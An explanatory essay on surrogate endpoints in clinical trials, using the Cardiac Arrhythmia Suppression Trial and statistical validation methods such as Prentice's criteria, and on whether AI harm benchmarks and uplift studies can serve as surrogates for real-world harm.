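# Surrogate endpoints in medicine and the measurement of AI harm

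## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why compare it with measures of AI harm?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a medical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is the standard example. A trial of a new pill can record blood pressure after two months instead of waiting years to see who has a stroke. If lower pressure reliably means fewer strokes, the two-month result is nearly as useful as a count of strokes. Medicine has used surrogates for decades. Some have worked well and others have badly misled doctors, and statisticians have developed ways to tell them apart.

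People who assess artificial intelligence are in a similar position. They want to know whether an AI system will injure someone or help someone else do so, but they mostly have test scores. Researchers have begun to ask whether those scores are surrogates in the sense used in clinical trials, and whether medicine's methods of checking surrogates would work on them.

### Trials, endpoints and risk ratios

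A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance. One group receives the treatment, and the other, the control group, receives a placebo (an inert copy of the treatment) or whatever doctors already prescribe. Because of the random assignment, the groups are alike on average, both in age and severity of illness and in characteristics nobody measured. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the cause. The treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to an outcome, and researchers estimate it by comparing the groups.

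Researchers running a clinical trial have to say in advance exactly what they will compare. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, describes an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that reflects an outcome of interest, down to the timing of the assessment and the tools for making it. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients directly, such as death or a stroke, and reflects how they feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint because they expect it to predict a treatment's effect on that endpoint. The glossary states that a surrogate does not itself measure the benefit of interest. For example, a treatment may lower a patient's cholesterol, but the patient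 doesn't feel that change.

Trials often express a treatment effect as a risk ratio, the share of treated patients who suffer an event divided by the share of control patients who do. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 40 in the drug group have a stroke compared with 50 in the placebo group. The risks are 4% and 5%, so the risk ratio is 0.80, and the drug appears to prevent a fifth of strokes. A ratio of 1 would mean the drug has no effect, and a ratio above 1 would mean it does harm.

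Forty and fifty are small numbers, though, and luck could easily produce a gap of ten. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval around the ratio. If they repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true ratio. For the invented trial the interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.20, so the data fit both a drug that prevents nearly half of all strokes and one that causes a fifth more. Ten times as many patients with the same risks would narrow the interval to about 0.70 to 0.91, which excludes 1. The width depends mainly on the number of strokes, so most patients, who stay well, each add very little precision.

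### Why trials use surrogates

Trials can have few events to work with, even when the participants are at high risk. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 344,716 people from 48 randomised trials of blood pressure drugs. The participants were 65 years old on average, and nearly half already had heart disease or a past stroke. Half were followed for more than 4.15 years. During follow-up, 12.3% had a major cardiovascular event, meaning a stroke, a heart attack or other coronary disease, or heart failure that killed them or put them in hospital. Only 4.0% had a stroke, and 3.4% died of cardiovascular disease. Among people with earlier disease, the groups with the larger fall in blood pressure had 36.0 major events per 1,000 people per year, compared with 39.7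 in the comparison groups. To detect a difference of about four events per 1,000 people per year, a trial has to be very large or very long, and usually both.

One trial from 1985 enrolled 17,354 people with mildly raised blood pressure and followed them for five years. It is listed in a table in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012). But of 48 trials that reported strokes and met the paper's other main criteria, nine had fewer than five strokes in at least one group.

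A nurse can measure every patient's blood pressure at any visit, so every patient adds information and a trial can give an answer in weeks. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) notes that clinical endpoints also have many causes besides the one a drug acts on. This dilutes the expected treatment effect and further increases the number of patients a trial needs. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial whose main endpoint was the change in daytime blood pressure two months after randomisation, as a surrogate for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death from any cause.

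Surrogate endpoints are common in clinical trials. Manyara and colleagues report that 17% to 78% of trials use one as the main endpoint, depending on the disease and on how a surrogate is defined. According to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. Even when the surrogate is a good one, the smaller, shorter trials it allows give investigators little chance to notice a drug's harms.

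### Blood pressure, the easy case

Doctors trust blood pressure as a stand-in for cardiovascular events because many trials have lowered it and then counted the events. In the pooled data from Adler and colleagues, each reduction of 5 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, cut the risk of a major cardiovascular event by about 10%. The hazard ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.94) for people with no earlier disease and 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92) for people with earlier disease. A hazard ratio is similar to a risk ratio but also takes account of when the events happen. Larger falls in pressure brought proportionally larger benefits. An earlier pooling of published results, which *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* cites, fits this well. In that analysis, a fall of 10 mm Hg went with 20% fewer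 major events.

Even blood pressure has limits as a surrogate. Lassere and colleagues used 18 placebo or no-treatment trials to estimate how far a drug must lower blood pressure before one can predict a benefit. They found a threshold for strokes, but in the same trials they could not find any reduction large enough to predict fewer deaths. A claim that blood pressure is a valid surrogate therefore has to name the outcome. Validity also depends on the kind of treatment. The FDA warns that a therapy can improve a validated surrogate and still turn out useless or harmful in a new setting, usually because it has other effects that the surrogate doesn't capture.

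### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

A measurement can predict which patients will do badly without predicting how a treatment will affect them. Yellow stains on the fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains does nothing for the lungs. The FDA-NIH glossary therefore defines prognostic biomarkers and surrogate endpoints separately. A prognostic biomarker identifies how likely a patient is to suffer an event. Calling a measurement a surrogate endpoint is a much stronger claim, because it has to predict the benefit or harm of an intervention.

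*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, includes two trial teams' published justifications for their surrogate endpoints. One team used a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium. They acknowledged that no published data documented a clear clinical benefit from such a fall. They relied on observational studies in which patients with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths, cardiovascular events and fractures than patients with lower levels. The other team used systolic blood pressure and cited 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in pressure went with larger reductions in cardiovascular events. Only the blood pressure evidence helps predict what a new drug will do, because it compares the effects of treatments rather than patients with different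 hormone levels.

Observational evidence can turn out to be right. Cohort studies, which follow people without assigning them any treatment, had implied that a systolic pressure 10 mm Hg lower, or a diastolic pressure (the lower reading) 5 mm Hg lower, should go with 36% fewer strokes. *Preventing the Progression of Prehypertension to Hypertension* compares that figure with the 41% reduction in the drug trials (interval 33% to 48%). For coronary heart disease, the cohorts implied a 25% reduction and the trials found 22%. The match is good evidence that high blood pressure itself causes much of the damage, but nobody could have known that from the cohorts alone.

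Cancer patients whose tumours shrink on treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not, so many researchers have used tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that free the immune system to attack a tumour. If shrinkage were a good surrogate, the drugs with the largest effect on shrinkage would also have the largest effect on survival. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.89. The relationship was modest, and 24 trials were too few to estimate it precisely.

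A measurement can predict how patients will fare but still be a poor guide to whether a treatment helps them. It may lie off the path by which the disease does its damage, like the stain on a smoker's fingers. Or it may lie on one of several paths, while the drug works mainly along another. The worst case is a drug with a harmful side effect that the measurement doesn't capture. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, but certain drugs that suppressed them tripled the death rate when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally tested them against placebo. DeMets and colleagues quote the phrase "a correlate does not a surrogate make", from an older paper by two of them, to summarize the lesson.

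### Measures of AI harm

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary prose, as ChatGPT does. The counterpart of a clinical endpoint for these systems is the harm outcome, meaning the injury, loss or death itself. Examples include a death that follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, a pensioner's loss of savings to a fraud that an AI system scripted, and casualties from an attack with a pathogen that an AI system helped someone make.

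Evaluators mostly report a harm measure instead, which is any number offered as evidence of the harm an AI system does or could do. Many harm measures come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks that evaluators give to an AI model, with no human user involved. It might consist of several hundred virology exam questions or several hundred requests for help with a crime. For the requests, the score may be the refusal rate, the share that the model declines. One well-known benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is explicitly named as a substitute. Waters explains in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that it covers knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge or forms a component of it, and so avoids testing dangerous capabilities directly.

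Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine and a textbook. An uplift study measures this with an experiment in which everyone attempts the same task, but only some participants, usually chosen at random, get the AI system. Researchers then compare the groups. The result is a treatment effect, which they can report as a ratio of success rates with a confidence interval, as in a drug trial. But this is an effect on task performance, and someone who grows a harmless virus in a supervised laboratory is still many steps away from hurting anybody.

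Waiting to measure the harm itself is often impractical, partly because, as in medicine, the events are few and slow to arrive. Other reasons are specific to AI. A drug company can keep its pill off the market while it counts strokes among trial volunteers. An AI developer has to decide on release before the public has used the model, and that decision is supposed to prevent the harms a study would count. The gravest harms are so rare that a study of any realistic size would record none of them, and no ethics committee would let researchers give an AI system to half of a group of would-be attackers and then count the deaths. A study as long as the blood pressure trials would also end years after developers had replaced the model. More common harms, such as wrong medical advice, are easier to count, but for a new model the counting still starts after people have begun to rely on it.

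Three papers from 2026 draw the comparison with medicine directly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) discusses tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. She applies a condition from the theory of surrogates, that a proxy must predict the real endpoint in the population at issue before it can support any claim about that endpoint. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each change to an AI product like a clinical trial and asks whether the change in an automated score predicts the change in user behavior. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that even a well-made medical benchmark cannot establish by itself whether its proxy tracks patient outcomes, and they look to the use of surrogate outcomes in drug trials for guidance.

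The distinction between predicting how patients will fare and predicting how a treatment will affect them also applies to AI. A benchmark may correctly rank models by what they know without showing how access to any one of them affects its users or their victims. Before relying on a harm measure as doctors rely on blood pressure, people need to know which AI harm measures are surrogates, for which harm outcomes, and how anyone could check that a difference in the measure predicts a difference in the harm.

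## What went wrong in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial?

In the 1980s, American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they believed the irregular beats were killing people. The randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief, and the drugs raised the death rate. The failure is unusually easy to interpret because the investigators had confirmed that the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, improved in each patient before the comparison began.

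### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and often damages the electrical system that times the beats. This commonly causes ventricular extra beats, in which a lower chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper on industry funding of research, describes the reasoning of the time. An extra beat pumps too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that kills within minutes. If extra beats set off fibrillation, a drug that removes them should prevent sudden deaths.

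The observational evidence was strong. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the increase in the risk of cardiac death among people with ventricular arrhythmia at almost fourfold. One could object that badly damaged hearts both misfire more and fail more, so that the extra beats are only a sign of the damage. Cardiologists had thought of that. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial written a few months after the first results, points to several studies in which frequent extra beats predicted death independently of the ejection fraction. (The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber expels with each beat, and it is the usual measure of how weak a heart is.)

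So doctors had a plausible mechanism and a large correlation that remained after adjusting for the most obvious confounder, but they had no trial in which suppressing the beats had reduced deaths. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did save lives after a heart attack, but it was unclear whether arrhythmia suppression was the reason, according to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the summary from the US heart institute that ran the study. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a systematic review in 1983 had already found no evidence that the rhythm drugs reduced death rates.

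The FDA had approved two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and for less severe ones that caused symptoms. Maloney writes that doctors also prescribed them widely for benign extra heartbeats, and that advertisements in medical journals played down the known risk that the drugs could cause arrhythmias. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. The cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical because they believed the drugs obviously worked.

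### The run-in

The heart institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients in 1982 and started enrolling for the full trial in 1987. Eligible patients had at least six ventricular extra beats an hour on a portable recorder worn for at least 18 hours, few or no symptoms, and a weakened heart. The heart counted as weakened if its ejection fraction was 0.55 or less in patients within 90 days of their heart attack, or 0.40 or less in patients past 90 days.

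Before randomisation, eligible patients went through a run-in, during which doctors openly gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and adjusted the treatment until it worked or clearly would not. Patients passed only if they tolerated a drug and it removed at least 80% of their extra beats and at least 90% of their runs of rapid beats. The investigators then randomly assigned each patient who passed to stay on an active drug or switch to a matching placebo. According to their *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had started the run-in by March 30, 1989, and 1,727 (75%) had passed it.

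This was a sensible way to test the theory, because a patient whose extra beats persist on the drug can't show whether suppressing them helps. But it also favoured the drugs, because the run-in clearly filtered out many of the frailest patients and many of those who reacted badly to treatment. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, followed 318 people who survived the run-in but were not randomised. About 70% of them had dropped out because the drugs failed to suppress their extra beats or caused adverse events, and the rest because they or their own doctors asked. Of the 318, 8.5% died or needed resuscitation from a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the 942 patients who received placebo. The excluded patients were older and had weaker hearts, and the difference was no longer significant when Wyse and colleagues compared them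 with similar placebo patients.

### The deaths

On April 11, 1989, the trial's independent safety board reviewed the interim data. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final count, which includes a few more patients and covers an average follow-up of ten months.

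| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 people on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The risk ratio is about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.7. The difference of 4.8 percentage points means about one extra death for every 21 people who took one of these drugs for ten months. DeMets and colleagues overstate the result a little when they write that the drugs tripled the death rate. The interim ratio for deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia was higher, at 3.6, but it excludes deaths from other causes.

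All 63 people who died on the drugs had passed the run-in, so by the standard doctors were using, their treatment had succeeded. An initial failure to suppress the extra beats therefore can't explain their deaths.

Apart from the deaths, the drug and placebo groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina, further heart attacks and non-fatal rapid rhythms. A smaller trial that looked for side effects of that sort would probably have found the drugs safe. Arrhythmia did not cause all the excess deaths. Eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died in shock after another heart attack, which suggests that the drugs made the heart less able to survive a new injury.

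At the time nobody knew how the drugs killed. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* gives what is now the usual explanation, that the drugs were dangerous because patients' heart muscle was scarred and had a poor blood supply. Fewer than two in five of the trial's patients had had a bypass or a balloon procedure to restore blood flow. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guideline writers then extended the warning too far, to kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied. Doctors still use flecainide for some rhythm disorders in other patients.

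Across CAST and its sequel, the 1,778 people whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than the 1,173 whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for differences such as age and earlier heart failure. A doctor who saw only this difference could have wrongly concluded that the drugs were helping. Responding to the drugs was a sign of a healthier heart, but the drugs still made that heart more likely to stop. The trials could show this only by comparing responders who took the drugs with responders who took a placebo. Statisticians call such a case a surrogate paradox, because the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse.

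### Moricizine and the first fortnight

The interim data had shown no significant excess of deaths on moricizine, so the investigators continued with that drug alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to recruit people at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack. They also added a control group for the run-in, which turned out to matter more. Everyone in CAST had taken an active drug during that period, whereas in CAST-II the investigators compared the first 14 days of moricizine with placebo or no treatment.

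In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine (2.6%) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 (0.5%) in the other group. The ratio is about 5.6, but with only 20 events its confidence interval runs from below 2 to about 19. The investigators stopped the trial early because of these deaths and because they calculated a less than 8% chance that continuing would show a survival benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) also reports results for patients who went on to the long-term phase. There were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

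With the original design, the investigators would have seen only something like 49 against 42. Most of the harm came in the period that CAST had used to select patients, and anyone who died then would never have entered the randomised comparison. The estimate of one extra death per 21 patients for encainide and flecainide also leaves out any harm during that selection period. *Mortality following ventricular arrhythmia suppression by encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Epstein, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1993) analysed all three drugs together in 3,549 patients. After a year, 90% of those on an active drug and 95% of those on placebo were alive.

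### How many people died outside the trial

The best-known estimate, from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, is that antiarrhythmic drugs caused more than 50,000 deaths in the two years when CAST was enrolling. *Testing Treatments* repeats a figure of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States and compares it with American combat deaths in Vietnam.

Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tried to check such claims against national statistics. The age-adjusted death rate from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide reached the market, to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990. Sales of the new drugs dropped by 75% after the CAST announcement, but the death rate kept falling at the same pace. Anderson and colleagues calculated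 that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have stood out clearly from the trend.

Their check assumes that, without the drugs, the death rate would have followed a straight line. Another improvement in heart care during the same years could therefore have hidden the extra deaths. Anderson had also helped run CAST, so he had expert knowledge of the drugs but was not a neutral party in a public dispute about them.

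If all 200,000 users had been like the trial's patients, an excess risk of 4.8 points would mean roughly 9,700 extra deaths in ten months. But doctors also prescribed the drugs to many people with benign extra beats or rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart, so the toll from these two drugs was probably a good deal lower, perhaps low enough to escape notice in national figures. Moore's total also covers older antiarrhythmic drugs, some of which were probably dangerous too. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, which keeps patients in normal rhythm after an episode of atrial fibrillation. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine were still in normal rhythm, compared with 25% of the others, but 2.9% had died, compared with 0.8%. Without knowing how many users of each drug had damaged hearts, nobody can turn trial results into a reliable national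 count.

### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets use CAST as their classic example of a failed surrogate and describe four ways that surrogates can fail. They acknowledge that matching a case to one of the four is speculation, because even in hindsight doctors rarely understand everything a disease or a drug does. Several of the cases below could reasonably fit more than one.

**The surrogate is off the causal path.** A smoker's stained fingers are one example. Fleming and DeMets saw the same danger in a trial, then in progress, of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, which used a positive biopsy as the surrogate. About 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, but only 9% develop clinical disease and fewer than 3% die of it. A drug that prevented only the harmless tumours would reduce positive biopsies without saving any lives.

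**The disease causes harm along several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.** HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and for years researchers used the CD4 count as a surrogate in AIDS trials. The Concorde trial randomised 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take the drug zidovudine either immediately or once they fell ill. Over three years, the immediate group kept CD4 counts about 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre higher. But 175 people in that group progressed to illness or death, against 171 in the deferred group, and 95 died, against 76. In a review of 16 large trials, the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. The CD4 count was therefore a correct guide in nine of the 16 trials, which Fleming and DeMets compare to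 tossing a coin.

**The treatment has another effect that the surrogate does not measure.** Fleming and DeMets consider this the most likely explanation in most cases, and it fits CAST well. It also fits sodium fluoride, which many doctors prescribed for osteoporosis without FDA approval because it builds bone. In a four-year trial of 202 women, fluoride increased the mineral density of the lower spine by 35%. The women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. Some women had several fractures. The difference in spinal fractures is modest, but the threefold difference elsewhere is hard to dismiss. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bone denser but more brittle.

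Pfizer's drug torcetrapib is a more recent example. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72%. It also lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by about 25%. Pfizer tested it in some 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin, an established cholesterol drug. The company stopped the trial in December 2006. In the final count, 93 people had died on torcetrapib and 59 on the statin alone, in groups of almost equal size. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg, an effect unrelated to cholesterol. Judging by blood pressure trials, a rise of that size would explain only part of the excess deaths, so the drug probably did other damage too. The trial also left open whether raising HDL does any good, since the drug's harms could have outweighed a benefit.

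Older cholesterol treatments show such a trade-off more directly. In a pooled analysis of 50 trials that Fleming and DeMets cite, treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. Then in 1994 a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, reported a 25% fall in cholesterol and 30% fewer deaths. Cholesterol was a misleading surrogate for some treatments but not for simvastatin. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate can be misleading for one drug and not for another, even when both belong to the same class.

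**The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.** This can cause the opposite error, in which doctors reject a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated and often life-threatening infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. The cells fail to produce superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. Researchers expected interferon gamma, an immune signaling protein, to restore superoxide production. They first planned a trial so short that it could measure only superoxide production and the killing of bacteria, but before it started they redesigned it to run longer and count serious infections.

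Interferon gamma cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on superoxide or bacterial killing. If the researchers had kept to the original plan, they would have concluded that the drug did nothing.

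## How does medicine test whether a surrogate is valid?

Doctors had to count deaths to learn that encainide and flecainide harmed heart attack survivors. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed several methods for judging whether a surrogate is valid before relying on it causes such harm. Anyone applying medicine's approach to AI test scores would have to use these methods too. All of them require trials that recorded both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. The early methods relied on a single trial, but one trial almost never provides enough information, so later methods compare many.

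### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Under his definition, testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate amounts to testing whether it affects the clinical endpoint, so a treatment must affect both or neither.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put this in symbols. Z is the treatment a patient received, S is the surrogate and T is the true clinical endpoint. f(T) is the distribution of T among all patients, and f(T | Z) is its distribution among patients on treatment Z. If those two are equal, the treatment has no effect on the endpoint. The definition is then:

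f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

Prentice also gave four conditions that researchers can check in trial data:

- The treatment affects the clinical endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

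The requirement that the treatment make no further difference does most of the work. Call it the capture condition, because it says that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. To see why it matters, think of the risk in each group as a weighted average. For each value of the surrogate, take the risk at that value, multiply it by the share of the group with that value, and add up the results:

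f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) × f(S | Z)

Under the capture condition, patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whether they take the drug or a placebo. The drug can therefore change the overall risk only by changing patients' surrogate values.

The conditions guarantee Prentice's definition only when the surrogate has two values, such as normal and abnormal. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a counterexample with three values and 500 patients in each group. The event occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at the three values, regardless of treatment, so the capture condition holds exactly. The drug moves 200 patients from the middle value, half to the better value and half to the worse. A test on the surrogate would therefore find an effect, even though 280 of the 500 patients in each group suffer the event.

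A second difficulty arises even when the surrogate and the endpoint each have only two possible values. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon alpha, an immune protein, in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful, as 54% of patients on it had lost at least three lines after a year, compared with 38% on placebo. The surrogate figures at six months were almost the same (54% and 37%), and patients who had lost at least two lines by then had about 19 times the odds of losing at least three by the end of the year.

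The remaining condition is capture. Among patients who had lost fewer than two lines of vision at six months, 22.5% on interferon and 14% on placebo went on to lose three lines. Among those who had already lost two, the figures were 81% and 79%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so on the usual reading the condition holds. But the published counts give a combined odds ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.0. The data are therefore consistent with a surrogate that captures the drug's whole effect, and also with a drug that triples the odds of losing three lines in a way the surrogate misses.

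The capture condition requires that treatment have no effect on the true endpoint once the surrogate is accounted for. A significance test can fail to find such an effect, but it can't prove that there is none. A small trial therefore passes more easily than a large one, which is the opposite of what a test of validity should do. Researchers have nonetheless treated nonsignificant results as showing that the condition holds. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of one cancer trial, found no significant effect of treatment on five-year survival after accounting for early relapse (all p-values above 0.10) and concluded that the surrogates had met the condition.

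### The surrogate paradox in numbers

The capture condition is still a good guide to how a surrogate can mislead. In an invented trial of a heart rhythm drug, 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 take the drug. Without the drug, 60% of patients have a normal rhythm and 40% have an irregular one, which the drug corrects. The drug is also slightly poisonous and lowers survival by five percentage points in both kinds of patient.

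| Type of patient | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm anyway (600 per group) | 12 (survival 98%) | 42 (survival 93%) |
| Irregular unless corrected (400 per group) | 40 (survival 90%) | 60 (survival 85%) |
| All patients | 52 (5.2%) | 102 (10.2%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm from 60% to 100%, but 102 in 1,000 patients die on it, about twice as many as on placebo. On placebo, 2% of patients with a normal rhythm die, compared with 10% of the rest. A doctor who knew only the drug's effect on rhythm and these placebo death rates would expect 20 deaths in 1,000 on the drug.

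Three of Prentice's conditions hold here. The drug changes the death rate, it changes the rhythm, and patients with a normal rhythm die less often when the two groups are pooled (7.1% against 10%). The capture condition fails because, among patients with a normal rhythm, 10.2% die on the drug and 2% on placebo.

Part of that gap arises because the normal-rhythm group on the drug includes the 400 frailer patients whose rhythm the drug corrected. If the drug had no effect on survival, 5.2% of the normal-rhythm patients on it would die, which is still more than 2%. The capture condition would rightly fail in that case too, because the drug would have improved the surrogate without helping anyone.

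*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and treated patients must do at least as well as control patients with the same surrogate value. The invented drug meets the first two conditions but not the third. To check the third condition for a new drug, researchers need outcome data from patients who took it, but they use surrogates to avoid waiting for those data.

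A surrogate can cause the outcome and still mislead. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in causal terms, so that improving the surrogate improves the outcome rather than merely being associated with a better one. The invented numbers are consistent with such an effect. Correcting the rhythm may do nothing for the 400 patients while the drug lowers their survival by five points, or correcting it may raise their survival by three points while the drug's toxicity lowers it by eight. The death counts would be the same in both cases.

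In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin suggested looking at the patients whose surrogate the treatment does not change. If the treatment works only through the surrogate, it should not affect these patients' outcomes. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, call this requirement causal necessity. In the invented trial, 600 patients have a normal rhythm on either treatment. Their deaths rise from 12 to 42, so the treatment must harm them in some way other than by changing their rhythm.

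Real investigators would struggle to do this, because they see each patient on only one treatment. They can tell the two types apart by their rhythm on placebo, but everyone on the drug has a normal rhythm, so they can't identify the 600. They have to rely on assumptions, which the trial itself often can't check. The arrhythmia trial had an unusual advantage because its run-in let investigators see what each patient's heartbeat did on a drug before they randomised anyone.

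### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates could capture all of a treatment's effect, and Prentice's criteria have no way to express "most of it". In 1992 Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed measuring how much the surrogate captures. Let β be the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint and β′ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Then:

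Proportion explained = 1 − β′/β

The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate reduces the treatment effect, β′, to 0, and it is 0 if adjusting changes nothing. One proposed criterion for a valid surrogate is that the lower confidence limit of this proportion exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

The proportion of the effect that a surrogate explains is easy to understand but hard to estimate. In the eye trial, β is the logarithm of the odds ratio 1.93, or 0.66, and β′ is about 0.36, so the surrogate explains about 45% of the effect. But a rough 95% interval for that proportion runs from below zero to well above 100%, so we learn almost nothing about it from the trial. The interval is so wide because the calculation divides by β. The trial measured β with a standard error of about 0.30, so its true value could be close to zero,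 and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any answer.

According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, the confidence interval for the proportion of the treatment effect that a surrogate explains stays wide unless the effect is more than four standard errors from zero. In the eye trial, the effect was 2.2 standard errors from zero. Buyse and Molenberghs call an effect as large as the method needs "a rare situation". Surrogates are also most useful when trials of the endpoint itself are too small or too short to show a clear effect, and the proportion is least stable in those trials.

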